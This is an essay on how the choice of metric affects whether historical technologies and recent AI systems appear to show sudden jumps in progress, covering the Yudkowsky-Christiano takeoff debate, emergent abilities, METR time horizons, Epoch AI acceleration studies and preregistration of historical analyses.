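A list like this largely avoids picking technologies because they jumped, but it leaves the choice of metric open. Sempere did this deliberately because he wanted to include jumps that nobody can quantify. In his notes, he credits aluminium with a jump in cheapness, cars with one in the speed of production, and diesel engines with one in efficiency. He includes petroleum because its use grew rapidly after about 1850. For aviation, he mentions that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anyone before them. Each observation is reasonable, but a technology passed if it had jumped on anything, at any time in its history, so the 24% is weak evidence of how often a metric chosen in advance would jump.

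A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that some of the headings are very broad. "Robotics" covers many technologies, so it would be surprising if none of them had ever jumped. Sempere checked by sorting his list into broad and narrow headings and found big jumps in 24% of each. This is weak evidence because there were only 12 big jumps, but it doesn't suggest that breadth explains his result.

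The same team member compared the two surveys on the eight technologies that both covered. Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium-sized one. AI Impacts, using specific metrics and historical data, had found jumps in three. Some of the other five may have jumped on a metric that AI Impacts didn't or couldn't measure, as printing probably did. Even so, having to name a metric and find numbers for it removed more than half of the jumps.

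Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went through the 12 big jumps and asked in several cases what had jumped and whether people had been trying hard to improve it. He warned that he knew very little about most of these technologies. He accepted nuclear weapons, spaceflight and printing, thought rockets and aluminium were likely, and doubted or set aside the other seven. The use of petroleum, for example, will shoot up whenever oil replaces a worse fuel. Shah thought it was more relevant to ask whether people suddenly became much better at heating their homes or travelling long distances. Counting only the five jumps he found convincing lowers the rate from 24% to 10%, mostly because he asked about different quantities. He still considered 24% a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history.

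The transistor is a case where somebody did name a metric. Sempere had in mind the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible. Shah asked which metric it was supposed to have jumped on, since early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced. Another commenter proposed computations per dollar as the quantity people plausibly care about, and cited data from Nordhaus (2007), *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, in which the rate of progress hardly changed around 1959, when the MOSFET was invented.

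This is a much better test than a general impression, but it isn't decisive. Few if any computers can have contained a MOSFET in 1959, so the years when the device spread matter more. A large jump in computing power per dollar is also hard to achieve. Nordhaus reports that early studies found computer prices falling by 15 to 30% a year. At those rates, a ten-year jump would require the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 5 to 35 all at once.

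### Metrics that follow from a function

Koh and Magee had much less freedom to pick a flattering metric. They had already studied how well technology stores, transports and transforms information, and they applied the same three operations to energy. For each operation they took the desired output and, in most cases, divided it by something that limits engineers, such as volume, mass or cost. They followed the resulting eight metrics for as long as the data allowed, usually more than a century, and across changes of technology, so lead-acid and lithium batteries belong to the same trend. The metrics improved by between 3% and 13% a year, and Koh and Magee reported an "absence of capability discontinuities" even where one technology had displaced another.

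Koh and Magee's rule for choosing metrics left them free to decide which technologies to include. They left out explosives, partly because it is hard to get useful work from them, and did not examine nuclear fission or fusion. These limits are defensible for a study of batteries, power lines and engines, but they exclude the best-supported jump in the literature. The Fat Man bomb released more than 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosives. If energy per kilogram had been rising at the 2.8% a year that Koh and Magee found for storage, that jump would equal more than 270 years of progress.

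The fitted curves are also consistent with smaller jumps. Even with a 94% fit for stored energy per kilogram, a typical record would lie about nine years above or below the line if the records are spread evenly over time. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold might well pick out several jumps in the same data.

Even a very large jump can look small on Koh and Magee's graphs. They allow that there was "perhaps a modest capability discontinuity" when electricity replaced ropes, belts and shafts as the best way to transmit power over a distance. Yet they estimate that in 1890 electrical transmission was already about a hundred times as capable as mechanical transmission, measured by power multiplied by distance. Mechanical transmission was improving by only about 0.7% a year, so a hundredfold gain would have taken about 660 years at that rate (about 390 to 2,300 years, given their margin of error on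 the rate).

So if electrical transmission arrived at that level in one step, it was a large jump by any count in years. It looks modest to Koh and Magee because they plot it on a logarithmic scale and because electrical transmission went on to become about a hundred million times as capable as mechanical by 2005. They lack data on the earliest power lines and on mechanical transmission in the nineteenth century, and better records might show several smaller jumps instead. But although their study is known for finding no jumps, its data are compatible with one larger than that of the 1919 flight.

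### The same metric with opposite verdicts

Sood and colleagues take the opposite view. They model progress as sudden steps separated by flat periods, and they tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets. For each technology, they held back the most recent five years of data, fitted the model to the rest and used it to predict the missing years. The model predicted better than the smooth curves that researchers traditionally use. Sood and Gerard Tellis had already reported step-like progress in 14 technologies in 2005, and the later study adapts its list of metrics from the 2005 study.

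Sood and colleagues measured largely the same things as Koh and Magee, which counts against different metrics as the explanation for their disagreement. For car batteries, Sood and colleagues use watt-hours per kilogram, which is one of the eight energy metrics. For data transfer they use megabits per second, much like the "bandwidth" in Koh and Magee's earlier study of information technology. For computer memory they use bytes per square inch, while the closest measure in the information study presumably divides by volume. Only screens, printers and lighting have no close counterpart among the main metrics of the two functional studies.

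The teams disagree mainly because they use different definitions. Sood and colleagues count any improvement in the best product on the market as a step, "however small". Manufacturers don't release a better product every year, so almost any technology will stand still for a while and then move up. Suppose the best battery stores 12% more energy per kilogram every four years, with no change in between. This series is ideal for a model of steps and waits. It contains no jump under the method of counting in years, because each step delivers four years of progress after a four-year wait. On a graph covering a century, it would look like steady growth of just under 3% a year.

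They also follow each technology separately, whereas Koh and Magee follow the best available way of doing a job. This difference could affect the results in either direction. A new technology may overtake the old one gradually, so that the overall record stays smooth while the leading technology changes. Or it may be far ahead when it first appears, and then only someone who puts both technologies on the same trend will see the leap.

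When two sources gave different figures for the same year, Sood and colleagues kept the one that fitted better with the rest of the series. This is a sensible way to deal with mistakes, but it could have led them to discard a true report of an extraordinary advance in favour of a less accurate and less surprising one. Because the rule smooths the data, it can't be the source of the irregular progress that the study argues for.

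The choice of metric still affects what their survey can detect. They use one metric per market, the quality that their sources describe as most important to buyers. For monitors, it is pixels per square inch. But they also note that makers of the old cathode-ray screens competed on resolution, while flat liquid-crystal screens offered something new, compactness. The old monitors were bulky, so flat screens might have brought a jump in screen area per unit of depth that pixels per square inch can't show.

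Lighting is a clearer example of the metric shaping the result. Sood and colleagues measure the light that commercial lamps give per watt. Koh and Magee, in a side calculation, find that the efficiency of turning chemical energy into light rose by 3.6% a year. AI Impacts measures the greatest intensity of any artificial light and finds a jump of roughly 1,000 years, due to argon flashes, which use an explosive to make gas glow for an instant. All three metrics describe progress in artificial light, but only the intensity record includes devices that destroy themselves when used.

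Management researchers have argued over smooth and irregular progress for decades, and Sood and colleagues call the earlier research inconclusive. Some of that argument is about firms' skills rather than performance metrics. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, whose 1986 paper is a standard reference for irregular progress, distinguished changes that build on the skills firms already have from changes that make those skills obsolete. By that standard, lithium batteries could be a sharp break for a company that had spent a century perfecting lead-acid ones, even though energy per kilogram continued on the same trend.

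## Can the same freedom make a real jump disappear?

Someone who wants to deny that anything abrupt happened can also choose the metric afterwards, and usually has the easier job, because most metrics are smooth most of the time. For example, a graph of watt-hours per kilogram can be smooth even when a lead-acid battery company has just gone out of business. In the earlier example, each metric had a 30% chance of a jump in a jumpy world and a 10% chance in a smooth one. With eight independent metrics, at least one will stay smooth more than 99.9% of the time in either world. Even if a breakthrough had a 70% chance of causing a jump on each metric, at least one of the eight would stay smooth 94% of the time. The existence of a smooth metric is therefore almost no evidence that nothing abrupt happened.

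Choosing a different curve can also shrink a jump. AI Impacts estimates that the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

### Smooth in hindsight

The best-known version of this complaint comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In 2021 he debated Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher (not the economist who searched for breaks in GNP), about whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, describes Yudkowsky's view that progress may look gradual once we know which metric to graph, but not by the measures people cared about at the time. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. It earns a paper in a third-tier journal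 in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. A historian who later graphs effective IQ will find nothing unusual about the rise to 200, because IQ tripled that year as it did every year.

Yudkowsky's own examples were nuclear. An hour before the first reactor sustained a chain reaction, its pile of uranium was almost able to sustain one. So one quantity rose continuously, but the rise gave nobody useful warning. He also expected that some graph would make nuclear weapons look like business as usual, perhaps a graph of destruction divided by the industry's total spending. AI Impacts' average cost per ton of TNT equivalent, which includes development, is close to such a graph, and it shows the first bombs as a step backwards.

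A commenter on Sempere's survey of 50 technologies complained that with enough archives, hindsight and variables, anything can be made to look continuous. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs. A Spanish shipwright could have watched hulls grow over a lifetime, but the Aztecs had seen none of that growth when the Spanish arrived. The same ships can therefore be continuous progress for one group and a jump for another, and the choice of group is another degree of freedom. Sempere replied that he hadn't been looking for continuity, and that if he had, his count of 12 big jumps would be a minimum.

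### AlphaGo in stones and in Elo

Go is the case where the two sides came closest to settling on a number. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky considers this a clear break in the trend. Christiano measured it in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year since 1980, and he put DeepMind's strongest later version 7 to 10 stones ahead of that trend. He attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power and concluded that the program was perhaps six years ahead of schedule.

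Yudkowsky was suspicious of the unit. He thought the obvious metric was Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. He worried that somebody had searched the past until they found a metric that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he asked what the history of computer chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps.

Christiano answered that each of his stones represented a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He then redid the calculation in Elo. The program was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, and earlier progress had been about 200 points a year, so it had made 16 years of progress in five and was 11 years ahead. He lowered this estimate to account for hardware and because testing a program against itself exaggerates differences at the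 top. His final guess was about ten years, and he conceded that this was much bigger than his earlier figures.

The same program went from well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold to right at it. Nobody seems to have picked the first unit to hide anything, and part of the change came from a smaller allowance for hardware. But Yudkowsky's question showed how much the estimate could change.

A reader of Alexander's summary pointed out that Elo ratings would probably form a continuous line, with no jump, if the graph covered only Go, only inside DeepMind's London headquarters, and only four of the 54 years in which people had been writing Go programs. DeepMind's engineers could have drawn that graph as they worked, but Lee Sedol would not have had access to it.

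### Metrics that Christiano could name beforehand

Christiano's defence is that his rule for choosing metrics doesn't depend on hindsight. He expects steady progress on whatever a large industry is already working hard to improve, and accepts that qualities nobody is optimising often change rapidly. This resembles Grace's argument that progress is smoother on the metrics people value. The rule also gives him an answer to one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, the leap from chimpanzees to humans. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at it. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve steadily.

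His rule commits him to particular metrics, including world output. In 2018 he predicted that output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output had been doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8% a year. A four-year doubling requires 19% a year, so on this view people would see growth far above the historical rate before output first doubled in a year.

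Another is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. For one image-recognition test, this had been halving in a little over a year, and Christiano predicted that for other tasks it would usually fall by less than half each year. This prediction can be tested only because he named the metric in advance, and on the available evidence it was too cautious. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI measures general capability, not performance on one task. A steady sixfold fall is also smooth, so it doesn't refute his larger view.

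Yudkowsky agreed that world output was not a hand-picked metric. He objected that it is smooth because it adds up so many things that even a huge advance in one barely moves the total. He therefore expects output to stay close to its trend until AI can bypass the rest of the economy, by which time the graph will be no help. If he is right, a metric chosen honestly and long in advance can still conceal a jump. In response, Christiano asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies with the sort of abrupt impact Yudkowsky had in mind.

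### Thirty tokens in a row

Yudkowsky also asked how anyone would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the measure would capture the change in quality that people said they felt. Kokotajlo had a similar worry about perplexity. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues gave such cases a name, calling an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected many tests on which models scored near zero, or no better than chance, up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

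Some of this sharpness can come from the scoring. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is 30 tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability q, and it gets credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting credit is q^30.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 30 are right |
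|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising the per-token accuracy q from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the exact-match score from 4% to 74%. Such a metric can also produce a jump when jumps are measured in years of progress. If the error rate per token halves every year, from 40% to 20% to 10%, the exact-match score goes from practically zero to 0.12% and then to 4.2%. A straight line through the first two scores rises by 0.12 percentage points a year, so the third score is about 32 years ahead of it. An exponential through the same two points rises so steeply that the third score is below it.

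Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo tested this explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They first asked models of the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. On larger sets of questions, the small models also got a few answers right, so their accuracy had not really been zero.

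Next they examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that was the source of many of the claims. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence, and two accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option above all the others. For a family of Google models, the sharp rises disappeared when they replaced the second metric with a score based on the probabilities assigned to the options. Finally, they created "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks, which were not known for any, by using metrics such as one that counted an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a cut-off.

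Schaeffer and colleagues predicted in advance how changing the metric would affect the results if the scoring was responsible for the jump. That makes their finding much stronger than if they had tried metrics until one produced a smooth graph. But it shows where the sharpness came from, not which metric matters. Wei replied that the answer to a sum is either right or wrong, and that partial credit for a nearly correct one isn't very useful. A nearly correct bank account number isn't very useful either.

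Later research found sharp changes that the scoring doesn't explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous metrics. In 2025 Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained the same small models from different random starting points. Some runs learned the task and others didn't, and the proportion that succeeded changed gradually with model size. Anyone who trained only one model of each size might therefore see a jump or a steady rise, depending on luck.

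Akshit Sinha and colleagues applied the multiplication to long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If a task has many steps and a model gets each one right with probability q, its chance of finishing without an error falls to one half at a length of

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(q)

This is about 7 steps when q is 0.90 and 69 when it is 0.99. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible. Real models don't fit the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step tended to fall as a task went on, partly because a model that could see its earlier mistakes was more likely to make new ones.

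### How fast METR's time horizon is growing

The length of task that a model can complete half the time is now one of the most closely watched measures in AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025 as the "50%-task-completion time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Length here means the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the time the AI takes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

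That pace is remarkable, but it isn't an acceleration by itself. It curves sharply upward on a graph of hours but is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. People who claim that AI progress has sped up usually mean that this straight line has become steeper. METR's original estimate was a doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, estimates that growth went from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, or slightly more than twice as many doublings a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 40% and dates it to October 2024. Both describe the same metric, but with different break dates and perhaps different versions of the data.

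The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the change to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models. For example, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 3.6 months reported in November is almost exactly the old 109 days, so that figure alone is not evidence of a further acceleration since 2024.

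The choice of success rate matters less for the trend. The 80% time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes four times out of five, has a very similar trend to the 50% horizon, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also found that models perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, so a horizon of several hours doesn't mean that a model can do any job of that length.

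The human times are imprecise as well. METR averages the times of people who succeeded, typically from about four attempts per task, and uses an expert's estimate where it has no valid measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied these times and also took account of failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that is only a little over four months of progress. An error that affects all models equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

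In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. Someone who measured a jump within the 2-to-30-minute range would greatly exaggerate it.

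Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each system from its results on all the tasks, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates. The trend may therefore be a good record of ability at software tasks, even where "hours" is a misleading name for the units. It is less clear whether the trend extends to other work. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies of video understanding and of a broad range of economically relevant tasks in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success.

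### Epoch AI's search for a break

Epoch AI's main measure is its Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. It places models and benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises past a benchmark's difficulty. The index first appeared in 2025. According to *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023, which fall within the slower period.

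As in the dispute over 1929 and 1973, nobody had chosen April 2024 as the date of the break before seeing the data. Epoch AI had shown that its method could reliably detect an acceleration in artificial data. But it acknowledges that the test assumes a single break, while real accelerations may be more gradual.

Epoch AI's next study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), depended much less on a single choice. It tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four metrics. The data for each metric were prepared in four ways, one of which prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Researchers then fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the later data. The main test, chosen in advance, was a six-month forecast.

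Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined score on mathematics tests. Two lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI drew that division after seeing what reasoning models could do, and admits that it isn't clean, because training methods and the computing power spent on answers changed over the same months. Several accelerating curves that ignore the division also fit well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

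The fourth metric came from WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. A single straight line fit its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, and notes that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Anyone who used WeirdML alone would miss an acceleration that is well supported elsewhere. The three metrics that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have made a special effort, so anyone who used only those three might wrongly assume that the acceleration extends to every kind of work.

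EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found a further acceleration at one developer, Anthropic, on a benchmark index called AECI, but was uncertain about the cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check whether another metric would give the same answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

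Evidence from outside the benchmarks is mixed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looked at revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. Revenue seemed to be accelerating, mainly because of Anthropic, and computing prices might have been rising, which one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

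### Would someone who didn't know have chosen it?

We can test a metric that hides a jump the same way we test one that shows a jump, by asking whether someone who didn't know the outcome would have chosen it. Elo passes this test for chess. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) prefers Elo to its exponential, ExpElo, as a measure of computer chess because chess officials adopted Elo long before anyone was arguing about AI. A program that gains 200 Elo points a year is improving steadily when measured by Elo, but ever faster when measured by ExpElo.

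The graph of Go ratings inside DeepMind should be ruled out because nobody would have chosen one London office and those four years without knowing what happened there. A cut-off set just where an image-processing network begins to succeed should be ruled out for the same reason.

Exact match and accuracy per token both pass, since teachers have long marked sums right or wrong and researchers judged language models by how well they predicted the next word long before GPT-3. When one such metric jumps and the other improves smoothly, the jump is still real. A forecaster who knows that a task needs 30 correct tokens can even use the smooth metric to predict when the jump will come. For most important abilities, nobody knows the equivalent number, so this part of Yudkowsky's complaint still holds when hand-picked graphs are excluded.

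METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index only partly pass, because their creators defined them in 2025, after the acceleration that both metrics now show for 2024. Scores since then are a fairer test, though METR has changed its tasks in that time. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that in 2026 or 2027 growth would probably slow from tenfold a year, but by November 2026 it had not slowed.

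## Can the metric be fixed in advance when the history is already known?

Researchers can test METR's and Epoch AI's metrics without hindsight on new AI models, but a historian of the telegraph has to choose a metric already knowing what happened in 1858. Experimental scientists guard against hindsight by publishing their choices before they have results, and some have tried to extend the practice to data that already exist.

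In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues define a *pre-registration* as a time-stamped, read-only research plan that researchers write before they collect and analyse their data. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the researchers fix φ before they see y. Readers can compare the paper with the plan and notice any planned outcome that the paper leaves out. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), the OSF Registries platform holds more than 100,000 public registrations.

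For a *registered report*, researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they have results, while reviewers can still correct the design. The journal then either rejects the study or promises to publish it whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers check the finished paper against the plan. The promise removes the reward for a striking result, which an ordinary pre-registration leaves in place. Unlike AI Impacts' bounty for jumps, a registered report would reward a smooth history as much as a jump.

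### When everybody knows about 1945

Both formats work best when nobody knows the results yet. But historians of explosives already know that nuclear weapons came in 1945 and what those weapons were good at. If they register energy per kilogram as their metric today, they already know it will show a jump in 1945.

Researchers who reanalyse old surveys have a milder form of this problem. *Recommendations for Increasing the Transparency of Analysis of Preexisting Data Sets* (Weston, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) concedes that they can't prove they haven't peeked at the data or read other people's findings from them. Some scientists would therefore reserve the word "pre-registration" for new data. Weston and colleagues reply that every registration depends on trust, since a dishonest researcher can register a finished experiment, or file several plans and later cite the one that worked. As a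 safeguard that is harder to cheat, they suggest adapting registered reports to old data, because reviewers often demand changes to the analysis, and a result that someone had secretly worked out beforehand might not survive those changes.

*Preregistration of secondary data analysis*, a tutorial by van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues (2021), provides a preregistration form with 25 questions. Mertens and Krypotos (2019) offer a shorter one in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*. Most questions on the longer form cover ordinary choices, such as which variables to use, how to treat missing values and what result will count as support. In two others, each researcher separately lists any earlier work with the data, including relevant work by close colleagues, and anything they know that might bear on the result. At the end, the researchers promise that their answers are true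 and that they have filed no other plan for the same hypotheses and data.

Van den Akker and colleagues say that researchers with direct knowledge of the association they want to test should use other data or stop calling the analysis a test. Those with only indirect knowledge, meaning they know something related to the association, may go ahead if they declare it. In the worked example, two fictional authors ask whether religious people are more helpful. They know that agreeable people scored higher on similar measures of helpfulness in earlier work on the same survey, and that other studies have linked agreeableness to religion. They declare both facts and adjust for agreeableness.

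By this standard, nobody who has read about Fat Man can run a confirmatory test of whether explosive power per kilogram jumped in 1945. But researchers know less about most inventions, and as the search for penicillin's jump showed, they can know that an invention is famous without knowing the result. Even for the bomb, a researcher can commit in advance to a trend rule, a threshold and a way of handling gaps. The choice of trend rule alone can change the size of Fat Man's jump from thousands of years to millions.

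Researchers can also hide the history from themselves for part of the work. Weston and colleagues describe *data-blind analysis*, which particle physicists use. Someone alters the data, for example by shuffling the labels, and the analysts make every decision on the altered version before running the analysis on the real data. A colleague could give a historian a set of record series without names, units or dates, each ending just before the record in question. The historian would decide whether the trend is linear or exponential, where it starts and whether it is well established, without knowing whether the next point is a large jump, such as Fat Man, or a small increase, such as a slightly taller church. That would remove most of the hindsight from judgements such as Grace's about which jumps are robust. It wouldn't help with the choice of metric, because somebody has to choose the series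 first.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI systems, shows how much of an analysis researchers can preregister when the record already exists. Its plan fixed the outcome measure, the treatment of missing values and the rule for deciding which models were at the frontier, and the paper lists its departures from the plan. The plan was time-stamped before the manuscript went online, but this doesn't prove that it was written before the analysis.

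### Choosing a metric without hindsight

A historian who already knows the outcome can still choose the metric by a rule that doesn't depend on it. One such rule is to accept only metrics that appear in documents older than the event. This excludes the 140-character message, and it excludes explosive power divided by crew size unless an earlier document used it. But the historian still chooses the documents. The MAUD report would lead to the saving in aircraft, on which the atomic bomb did extremely well, while a manual for quarry owners would lead to the cost of breaking rock. The plan therefore has to name the documents too, for instance by taking every quantity in the article on explosives in a particular encyclopaedia. Old documents also omit qualities that nobody had yet thought to measure.

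Researchers could also derive the metrics from the technology's function, as Koh and Magee did when they divided an output by volume, mass or cost. For explosives, their rule would give energy per litre, per kilogram and per dollar, which include both the metric on which the bomb jumped and one on which it probably didn't. Researchers could still choose how to define the function, since releasing energy and destroying a city are both functions of a bomb.

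People who haven't seen the data could also choose the metrics. A researcher might ask engineers to list what matters in each of fifty technologies before anyone looks up a number. Nobody could then drop a metric because its history turned out to be smooth, or adjust its definition until a jump appeared. The engineers would still know what happened in 1945, though. To limit the effect of hindsight, the researcher could describe a need and a date, such as sending a message across an ocean in 1850, and leave out the invention. The researcher could also measure that effect by telling half of the engineers the invention and the other half only the need. If 30% of the first group's metrics jumped but only 15% of the second group's, knowing the invention would have doubled the apparent frequency of jumps.

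Campo-Rembado and Taylor (2009), in *Identification of technological discontinuities across industries and time periods*, detect discontinuities without using performance metrics. They assume that the volume of activity in an industry depends on two things that nobody can observe directly: the level of technological discontinuity and the opportunity cost of capital, meaning what investors could earn elsewhere. The residual, which is the unexpected part of the industry's volume, measures the discontinuity as a matter of degree. They compare the results with the histories of railways, wireless and computers, and find that the residuals also anticipated later jumps in product performance.

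Their method treats every industry the same way, so a researcher can't pick a flattering quantity for each invention. But it replaces that choice with a model, and the residual may include anything the model leaves out. A war or a speculative mania, for example, could presumably raise activity without any new technology. All three industries they examined in detail are famous for upheaval, so the comparison gives little idea of how often the method would raise a false alarm in a stable industry. A surge of activity is also different from a leap in performance, and the first atomic bombs might hardly register in the output of the explosives industry.

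Only forecasts of future trends meet the strict definition of pre-registration. Weston and colleagues recommend registering analyses of survey waves that nobody has collected yet. A historian of technology could similarly register a hundred metrics today, but would have to wait a long time for jumps to appear. Suppose that 32% of metrics have one large robust jump every two centuries, where the 32% is AI Impacts' figure and the period is a guess. A hundred metrics would then produce about 1.6 such jumps in ten years, and if the metrics were independent, the chance of seeing none would be one in five.

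Historians can also hold out part of their data, as FORRT's *Secondary Data Preregistration* recommends, and leave it unopened while they develop their methods on the rest. A team could choose its rules for trends, gaps and thresholds using half of its technologies, then apply them unchanged to the other half. This would test the rules fairly, although each technology in the second half would still need its own metrics.

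### A registration for artificial lighting

The example below combines several of these methods. It derives candidate metrics from what a lamp is for, checks them against old books, and leaves the researcher as little as possible to decide later.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | On how many of the listed metrics did artificial lighting jump between 1850 and 2020? |
| Candidate metrics | Light produced, divided by (1) energy used, (2) cost of lamp and fuel after inflation, (3) weight of lamp and fuel, (4) hours spent trimming, cleaning and refilling, (5) accidental fires |
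| Check for hindsight | Search one named library catalogue for English books on lamps printed from 1800 to 1849 and take the first ten. Keep a candidate only if at least one book compares lamps on it. Finish this step, and add the final list to the registration, before collecting any figures. |
| Data sources | Lighting manuals, makers' catalogues and published price histories. Spend ten hours on each metric and keep a log of every search. |
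| Which lamps | The best lamp on general sale in each year. Exclude prototypes. |
| Trend | Exponential growth between the last record and the most recent record at least 30 years older |
| Threshold | Ten years for a jump and 100 for a large one. Also report how many times better the new lamp was than the last record holder. |
| Established trend | Two people judge each series with names and dates removed, and without the new record. Both must agree that it has a clear trend. |
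| Missing data | Test a record only if at least three earlier ones exist, one of them at least 30 years older than the latest. If sources disagree about a value, count a jump only if it passes the threshold on every reported value. |
| Prior knowledge | Each author lists every history of lighting they have read and every result they remember. |
| Reporting | Publish the result for every metric, including those without usable data, and list all departures from this plan. Declare that no other registration exists for the same question. |

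The trend rule needs no judgement once the records are in. If v₀ is the older record, v₁ the last one and v₂ the new one, the calculation is

yearly growth g = (v₁ ÷ v₀)^(1 ÷ years from v₀ to v₁) − 1

size in years = ln(v₂ ÷ v₁) ÷ ln(1 + g) − years from v₁ to v₂

Suppose the best lamp gave 10 units of light for a given amount of energy in 1850 and 20 in 1885, with at least one record in between, and a new lamp gave 30 in 1890. Growth had been 2% a year, and at that rate the increase from 20 to 30 would have taken about 20 years. It took five, so the new lamp is about 15 years ahead of the trend. The thirty-year window is arbitrary, and a different window might give a different answer, but nobody can change it after seeing the result.

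When figures conflict, AI Impacts generally reports the low end of the range, such as 10 for a value somewhere between 10 and 12. That makes the record itself look smaller but can make the next one look like a bigger leap. The rule here instead counts a jump only if it appears with every reported value, which avoids this problem but may miss some real jumps.

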